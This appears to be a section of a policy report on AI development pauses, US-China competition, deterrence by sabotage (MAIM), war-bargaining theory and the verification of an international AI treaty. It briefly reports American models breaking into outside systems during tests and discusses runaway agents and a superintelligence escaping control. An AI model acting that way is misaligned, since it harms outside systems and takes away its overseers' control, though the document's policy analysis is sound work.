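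The waiting period has more effect because it repeats with each new model and slows the process by which AI improves AI. Suppose each model makes research 1.25 times as fast as the one before. If researchers have to use the old model for 14 days, they do work that would have taken 11.2 days with the new one, so they lose 2.8 days per model, or two weeks over five models. If each model instead doubled the speed of research, they would lose seven days per model. The rule therefore delays research most when progress is fastest, which is also when an intelligence agency would be most anxious about falling behind.

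### Five ways in which security pressure acts on a pause

A government that wants speed can turn to a competitor. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about use restrictions, but a company that fell behind after a long pause would face the same risk. Replacement is not always easy. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* reports that the Air Force told major contractors in July to remove Anthropic's products from their weapons software by 1 September, and that they learned within a month that they could disregard the order for now. A pause of a few weeks is probably too short for most customers to leave. But the government controls whether competitors may legally agree to slow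 down together, so it can keep this pressure in place by refusing a waiver.

Fear of falling behind also shapes companies' safety promises. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. By 2024 the company could consider lower safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, and since February 2026 its commitment to delay has applied only when it is ahead. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework also lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Each exception is reasonable for the company that writes it, but together they mean that one careless developer, in either country, can release all the others from their promises. The exceptions also give weight to what a government tells companies about China's progress, especially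 when its claims rely on secret intelligence that the companies cannot check.

When a company restricts the release of a finished model, the state may still have access to it, as the NSA did with Mythos. Pausing general release can therefore widen the gap between a security agency and everyone else, including foreign agencies that would have bought the model. This gives national security officials a reason to support limits on sales while opposing limits on training. It also means a developer can hold a model back for safety and still speed up its military use.

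The China argument could plausibly weaken public support for a pause, because a voter who wants AI to slow down may still not want China to win. But there seems to be no polling that isolates this effect, and the argument did not prevent what Johnson called a broad voter backlash against AI in the November midterm elections. Superville and Tang found Americans in both parties worried about data centres, electricity bills and water. The argument's effect on politicians is easier to see, since Trump and the House speaker both gave China as their reason for rejecting a slowdown.

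Security pressure can also favour a delay. An agency that wants to keep the American lead has good reason to want protections for the next model's weights in place before the model exists. As a rough calculation, suppose that theft would wipe out a 26-week lead and that the delay would use up six weeks of it. The delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of theft by at least 6/26, or 23 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from six weeks' work. If another American company is level, the delay doesn't reduce the country's lead, so any reduction in the chance of theft is worth having. Officials have already asked companies to hold back research on breaking encryption, partly for fear that China would steal it, though no agency is known to have asked for or endorsed Anthropic's training delay.

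### Who should set the pace?

Some critics think Anthropic has done far too little. Lifland welcomed the November essay as a step in the right direction but argued for pausing AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States was serious about a deal. In this view, a purely domestic slowdown cannot be enough, because making the risk very small would take many years and the American lead is much shorter than that. But if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, even Lifland would resume development, as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

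Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected to Anthropic's theory of how it improves the industry, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". In this theory, a leading company adopts good safety practices, and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz replied that a company has to race towards superintelligence to lead in this way, which pulls its competitors in the same direction, and that Anthropic's idea of the top is still "woefully inadequate". On China, however, Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei that the United States has other ways to hold its rival back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. The lead-time figures support this for precautions that last weeks, but not for the years that Lifland wants.

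At the other extreme, Trump called the companies' concerns "a hoax", and Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, dismissed the risks as overblown. Huang has an interest in the outcome, because companies that slowed down would buy fewer of Nvidia's chips. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. The question is fair, but companies that ask for rules against their own interest may be sincere. Sacks's answer, that the rules would mainly hurt newer rivals, fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. It doesn't fit a 90-day wait before a company can use its best model in research, which would hurt the leading company most.

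In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) accepted that the danger may be real but denied that Amodei should be the one to manage it. He argued that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. Anthropic's removal of its pause promise in February shows that this can happen. Karpf also doubted that embedded evaluators could stay independent. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the law requires those supervisors, whereas Anthropic can end its arrangement with evaluators. An evaluator who sits beside much better-paid Anthropic staff may also hope to join them. Karpf compared the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

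This criticism is strongest against the voluntary measures. Amodei's November essay partly answers it by calling for legally required evaluators and an agency that could block a model. Karpf would still object to the industry designing its own regulator, and pointed to the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, which could already do more to hold the companies liable for harm.

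Government control is also a problem because officials who want speed would decide when to slow down. They would also rely on claims about the race that outsiders cannot fully check. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, noted that the Pentagon's January strategy treats an AI arms race as a settled fact, and argued that nobody outside the AI companies can measure who is winning. That argument goes too far for released models, which Epoch AI and CAISI both test, but it is fair for the unreleased models that a pause would affect.

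Congress could take the decision away from both the companies and the White House, though Trump can veto a bill. Johnson reported that Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority if his party won the chamber. The Democrats won it in November.

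## How do rival governments respond to a lead?

A government that has fallen behind in AI can try to catch up, steal what it lacks, sabotage the leader's work, attack the leader or negotiate. China has mostly tried to catch up, although American companies accuse its developers of copying their models. In September 2026 it also agreed with Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents. There is no public evidence that any government has sabotaged a rival's training run or used force to stop one. Strategists take both possibilities seriously because a country that expects its rival to become much stronger may prefer to act before that happens.

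### Catching up

Beijing answered American chip controls by spending more on its own chips. In May 2024 it gave the third round of a state chip fund 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. It has also discouraged purchases of some American chips that Washington still allowed. In September 2025 China's internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Such restrictions leave Chinese developers with less computing power in the short run, but they give Huawei customers. They also weaken the American argument for selling chips to keep China dependent, because Beijing can recognize that aim and refuse the chips.

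Chinese factories still need foreign machines to make advanced chips, and Washington may tighten restrictions on those machines. In 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act, a bill that would align allied countries' controls on the machines with American ones, according to Fudan University in Shanghai.

China has its own export controls. In 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking, and in October 2025 it announced broad controls on rare earths, which are used in magnets for motors and missiles. Beijing suspended the new rare-earth rules for a year after Trump and Xi met in Busan at the end of that month. *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (May 2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that Beijing wanted to buy time and head off new American tariffs and export controls. Both aims make sense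 for a country that is behind but expects to gain ground.

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed controls on AI exports. AsiaOne (2026) reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* that the draft lists 23 technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters. It would restrict companies from running certain models on servers abroad, but foreigners could still use those models through a website or an app. Already published technology is exempt. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay free to export and that its aims included preventing misuse. ChinaTalk reported that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. The draft suggests that Beijing now thinks Chinese developers have methods worth protecting. It would do little to slow American developers, who depend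 much less on Chinese technology than Chinese developers do on American chips.

China's army is also adopting commercial models. Reuters reported in 2025 that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's technology. It also reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had used DeepSeek to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so the army can run the model on its own networks without negotiating use restrictions. But these claims come from an arms maker and researchers with something to promote, and China has not fought a major war since 1979. Outsiders therefore have little idea how long the Chinese army takes to turn a model into a tool its units can rely on.

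### Stealing

American companies and agencies want to make model weights harder to steal. Katzke and Futerman (2024) pointed out in *The Manhattan Trap* that China's leaders can tolerate an American project to build superintelligence as long as their spies can keep China close behind, but may decide that only force can stop it if better security shuts those spies out. Very strict security also tends to concentrate the work in a few places, which makes the project easier to destroy in a single strike.

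This means that security alone will not make a lead safe, and a government that locks its rival out may need to reassure it in some other way. Weights still need guarding, because criminals and smaller states could steal them too.

### When would a weakening country fight?

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so they should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to war. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gave two main reasons why rational leaders sometimes fail to find one.

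Secret information is one reason governments can fail to settle a dispute without war. In 1904 Japan's leaders had a much better idea than Russia's of how well the Japanese army would fight, but they could not prove it without revealing how they planned to win. An intelligence agency with an unreleased hacking model has the same problem, because demonstrating the model would help the target repair its networks. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's ideas to AI, notes that satellites can reveal a data centre's size but not the algorithms running in it.

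The other reason is the commitment problem, in which a country cannot bind itself to keep a promise that it will later have reason to break. Suppose that two countries dispute something worth 100 points. Each now has a 50% chance of winning a war over it, and a war would destroy 20% of its value. One country is about to build much better AI, which will raise its chance of winning to 80%. The weakening country has two options:

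- If it fights now, it can expect half of the 80 points that survive, or 40.
- If it waits, the stronger country could later expect 80% of 80 points, or 64, from a war. It will therefore accept no less than 64 in a peaceful settlement, which leaves the weakening country at most 36.

The weakening country does better by fighting. Yet both countries would prefer a permanent even split, which gives each 50 points, to a war now, which gives each 40. The rising country can promise an even split today, but nobody can make it keep that promise once it is strong enough to demand 64.

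Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that a patient country in this position will fight if:

fall in its chance of winning × (1 − share destroyed) > share destroyed

A patient country is one that cares much more about the long run than about the short time before the shift. In the example, 0.3 × 0.8 is 0.24, which is more than 0.2. The table shows how the choice changes with the size of the shift and the cost of war:

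| Its chance of winning | Share destroyed | Value of fighting now | Most it can get by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 50% to 35% | 20% | 40 | 48 | Wait |
| Falls from 50% to 20% | 20% | 40 | 36 | Fight |
| Falls from 50% to 20% | 30% | 35 | 44 | Wait |
| Falls from 50% to 0% | 30% | 35 | 30 | Fight |
| Falls from 50% to 0% | 40% | 30 | 40 | Wait |

Even a complete loss of power does not justify a war that destroys 40% of what is at stake. A nuclear war between China and the United States would destroy far more than that, which is a good reason to expect neither to start one over AI. But a cyberattack or a limited strike would do much less damage, so leaders might be tempted to try one if they believed they could keep it from escalating. The table also assumes that a later war would be as destructive as one now. If superintelligence let the stronger country win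 with almost no losses, waiting would leave the weaker one with almost nothing, and it might accept a much more destructive war now to prevent that.

Fearon stressed that the weakening country fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, and may not expect an invasion at all. An American promise never to attack China would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved, since Beijing could still expect to lose every later dispute over trade, territory or technology.

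In 1914 German leaders feared Russia's growing army. Russia could have promised not to press its advantage in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia became stronger. Fearon thought this fear made Germany more willing to risk war, though he doubted it caused the war by itself.

For AI, the most obvious flashpoint is Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Bauschard cites a March 2025 FP Analytics report warning that China might move against Taiwan, or disrupt American AI work, if it believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to build such systems, in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. A war game shows what its players thought plausible, so it is weak evidence about what Chinese leaders would do.

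A weaker country could instead try to make its nuclear forces harder to disable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that a state losing ground might let machines make launch decisions, and cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. That would make a surprise attack on the state less attractive but a false alarm much more dangerous.

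The rising country can reduce the danger by limiting its own growth. In Fearon's model, it may even gain by giving up some of its new strength, because it avoids an attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests training a superintelligence to refuse to help its own country overpower others. Rivals would trust this safeguard only if the government could not remove it. The Pentagon has been trying to get rid of much milder restrictions, so it would probably resist this one.

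### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argued that a country close to superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival whether it kept control of the system or lost it, so its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. If every government expects this, none has much reason to try for a monopoly on superintelligence.

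They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival could escalate in steps:

1. Spy on a developer's staff, devices and messages.
2. Secretly corrupt training data or model weights, or make chips fail more often.
3. Openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply by computer.
4. Bomb the data centre or its power plant.
5. Threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

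Hendrycks and colleagues thought that no large project could protect itself against all of this. An underground data centre might take three to five times as long to build and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and a disloyal employee could still damage it. They doubted that a voluntary moratorium would work, because armies want the dangerous abilities it would forbid.

They also recommended ways to stop sabotage from turning into war. Governments could explain in advance how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them. Inspections would help prevent attacks on sites that only ran chatbots, and AI systems might eventually carry them out without revealing a project's secrets. Governments could also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of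 1972.

The scheme works only if governments can tell how close a rival is. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concluded that it would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it. A large data centre is easy to see, but the most important progress may be a better training method or an unreleased model, which are harder to detect. Rendall and colleagues added that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. During the missile gap, intelligence agencies badly misjudged even weapons that they could count.

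It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. AI improves through a series of models, each helping to build the next, so there may be no single step that everyone recognises as a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues listed setting escalation thresholds among the "wicked problems" that have no tidy technical solution. A government may act too late if it waits for certainty, or attack a project that was never a threat if it acts early.

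Sabotage may also escalate. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that better security and surveillance could make quiet sabotage impossible, leaving governments with only missiles to threaten each other, which would be far less stable. Preventing theft and preserving the option of quiet sabotage are both sensible policies, but they conflict because much of the security that keeps thieves away from model weights also keeps out saboteurs. American companies that are hardening their systems against Chinese spies may therefore be removing the least dangerous way for China to stop them.

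Hendrycks and colleagues use Stuxnet as an example of covert sabotage, but it is a discouraging precedent. The malware damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them and later enriched much more uranium, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. The sabotage delayed Iran without deterring it, partly because a victim that blames faulty equipment does not know that anyone is threatening it.

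Hendrycks and colleagues claimed that MAIM already described relations between the AI powers. Events in 2026 give this claim little support. American companies openly use AI to build better AI, and the US government says it wants dominance, yet no known attack has stopped the companies. China may have sabotaged training runs without anyone noticing, since training often goes wrong for ordinary reasons. More probably, its leaders do not yet believe that the American lead threatens their survival. Rendall and colleagues saw no sign that China was determined to race to superintelligence.

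### Does a race defeat its own purpose?

Katzke and Futerman argued that a race to build superintelligence is self-defeating if two assumptions hold: the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this. People who want the United States to race usually make both assumptions.

If superintelligence is decisive, China and Russia have reason to attack before the United States gets it. Washington could avoid this only if its rivals did not understand the danger, if it could keep the project secret, or if its rivals thought they might win the race. But rivals that did not understand the danger would not be racing, and a project of that size would be hard to hide. If rivals thought they could win, the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety.

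A system able to defeat every army would also be catastrophic if it escaped control. One country could probably pull that far ahead only if AI improved extremely quickly, which would leave little time to develop controls. If the system did obey its owners, the few people in charge of it would have overwhelming power at home as well as abroad, which could end the democracy that Americans had entered the race to defend.

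Katzke and Futerman concluded that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for the Stag Hunt, in which each country will hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. They illustrated this with made-up payoffs. These are the points that one country gets:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 10 | 0 |
| It races | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the rival holds back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* points, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when *p* is more than 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman thought inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 points, *p* would have to exceed 50%.

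The result depends on how leaders see the dangers. If they valued winning alone at 12 points, they would race whatever the rival did, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Katzke and Futerman also showed how a government could knowingly gamble with human survival. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they do not. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build one. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one to 5% would reverse the decision.

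Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argued that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. These arguments are persuasive against anyone who thinks superintelligence is near and would be decisive, but less so against an official who merely wants better AI than China has. Katzke and Futerman did not object to a general technological lead. Fearon thought it far-fetched that two states able to talk to each other would fail to solve a Stag Hunt. If China and the United States fail, the most likely reasons are that their leaders do not fear the race enough or cannot check what the other country is doing.

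### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China has shown some interest in limits on military AI. In November 2024 Xi and Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In August 2026 *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* reported that some Chinese officials were privately discussing forms of arms control for AI, though nobody knew how it might work. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, said China had refused to engage on nuclear arms and missile defence but seemed more interested in AI. He thought Chinese officials saw "a gap in capability that may play to our strengths". If he is right, the American lead gives Beijing a reason to negotiate.

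Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Before Xi's return visit, the two governments planned talks that the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described as their first AI dialogue under Trump. The visit produced agreements to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both governments' statements. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they would also speed up work on military crisis communications.

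The two statements used different names for the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government's statement still called it AI.

An incident channel between the United States and China could be useful even if neither country slows down. In the summer of 2026, American models broke into outside systems during tests. If a runaway American agent shut down a Chinese water plant, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident or an attack, and a call from Washington could help. The United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline for similar reasons in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. But a hotline works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023, after American jets shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister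 declined a call from the American defense secretary.

The channel does not limit what either country may build. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported that the summit produced few breakthroughs, and that Xi wanted AI to develop under human control while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. In May, Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) had asked whether the leaders could move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation. The September agreements are still mostly procedural, though governments usually need some procedure before they can negotiate harder issues.

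Some American lawmakers want more dialogue with China on AI. On 5 November James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, called for it to be "permanent, serious" (DiMolfetta and Robles, 2026, *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI*). He argued that the Communist Party does not want rogue agents hacking its systems and water authorities any more than Americans do. Walkinshaw was speaking for himself, but his party had just won the House.

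### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain has no frontier developer comparable to the American ones, so it has more influence over rules than over the pace of development. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) said in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

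The G20 is a reasonable place to try, because China and the United States both belong to it and neither would have to accept the other's draft. Britain's AI Security Institute has also tested American and Chinese models, and that experience could help with the independent checks. But G20 leaders decide by consensus and cannot enforce their decisions, so the compact could easily become a statement of principles that everyone can sign. Human control is also a vague promise, since American policy already requires people to select every target and that did not protect the school in Minab.

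A parliamentary committee asked for a British AI law in September, but Burnham has put international principles first, Business Quarter (2026) reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*. This avoids binding British companies before their competitors are bound, but it also means Britain is asking other countries for commitments that it has not yet written into its own law.

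### What would an agreement have to verify?

An agreement to slow down needs a way to catch cheating. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public proposal. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods. Their draft treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing AI. China and the United States would lead it, and could each independently check the other's compliance.

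Inspectors would need to answer several questions.

Governments would have to find existing AI chips and track new ones as they left the factory. They could use sales records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Scher and colleagues rejected voluntary registration because each country would assume the other was hiding chips.

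Inspectors would need to know what the chips are doing, because the treaty would forbid any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the upper limit, so the treaty would rule out new models on the scale of ones that already exist. An H100 chip running at half its peak speed performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them would need about two years to reach the upper limit, whereas a data centre as large as Huawei's at Horinger could reach it in under four hours. Small groups of chips are therefore a minor danger, but an inspector who visits a large site once a month could miss a violation. Scher and colleagues wanted inspectors to have continuous access until engineers could build tamper-resistant monitors into the chips.

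Researchers have been cutting the number of operations it takes to train a model of a given ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in just over four years, and a country could then train it without telling anyone. The treaty would therefore ban some research as well. This is the weakest part of the scheme, because satellites can't detect new ideas. But Scher and colleagues thought that only thousands or tens of thousands of people had the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers.

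Scher and colleagues estimated that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before a third country did. Members of the agreement would deny chips to countries that stayed out. If that failed, they could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage a forbidden project.

Other designs are more flexible. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Owners of large computers would report their use to this agency, which could lower the limit on computation as algorithms improved.

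Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their proposed AI treaty did not exist and that delay would make it harder to enforce. Their draft controls training but mostly leaves people free to run existing models. They warned that this would not be enough once a model could do much of the work of AI research, because inspectors would then also have to monitor how people used it. By late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of AI research, so negotiators would probably need a stricter treaty than the draft.

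### Why both sides might refuse

The leading country would give up an existing advantage in return for a promise. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that their treaty would cede America's technological lead. An American president who signed it would have to tell voters and investors that the danger justified giving up that lead, and Trump has taken the opposite position. American officials would also worry that China might cheat through secret research, which is harder to detect than a large data centre.

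The prospect of inspection can deter a country from agreeing to arms control. Katzke and Futerman drew on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control often fails because inspectors must see enough to catch cheating but not so much that they learn how to attack. The problem is smallest when a military technology is easy to distinguish from civilian ones and few people depend on it. Katzke and Futerman thought a superintelligence project would meet both conditions. Their argument was more convincing in 2024 than it is now, because the companies closest to superintelligence also serve offices, hospitals and the Pentagon, often from the same kinds of data centre.

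A country that is behind has different reasons to refuse a freeze. A freeze would leave the United States with more chips and better models than China, including models that are good at breaking into foreign networks. If Washington later walked out, it could restart with far more computing power than China had. Chinese leaders might then conclude that they had helped to make a temporary American lead permanent. They would also have let foreign inspectors map their data centres while China was weaker. Moscow, also behind at the time, refused similar inspections when it rejected the Baruch Plan.

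Even if perfect inspections showed that the United States was obeying the treaty, China could still object to its terms. The United States would have to offer something in return, such as access to its models or chips for civilian use. Scher and colleagues suggested access to AI infrastructure as a reward for joining. But chips that China received under the treaty would help it catch up if the treaty collapsed, so the American officials who most want to preserve the lead would find this the hardest concession to make. Lifland, who wants the United States to pause before it negotiates, names the draft treaty as one possible deal. Pausing first might persuade Beijing that the offer was not a trap, but the United States would give up part of its lead before China had agreed to anything.
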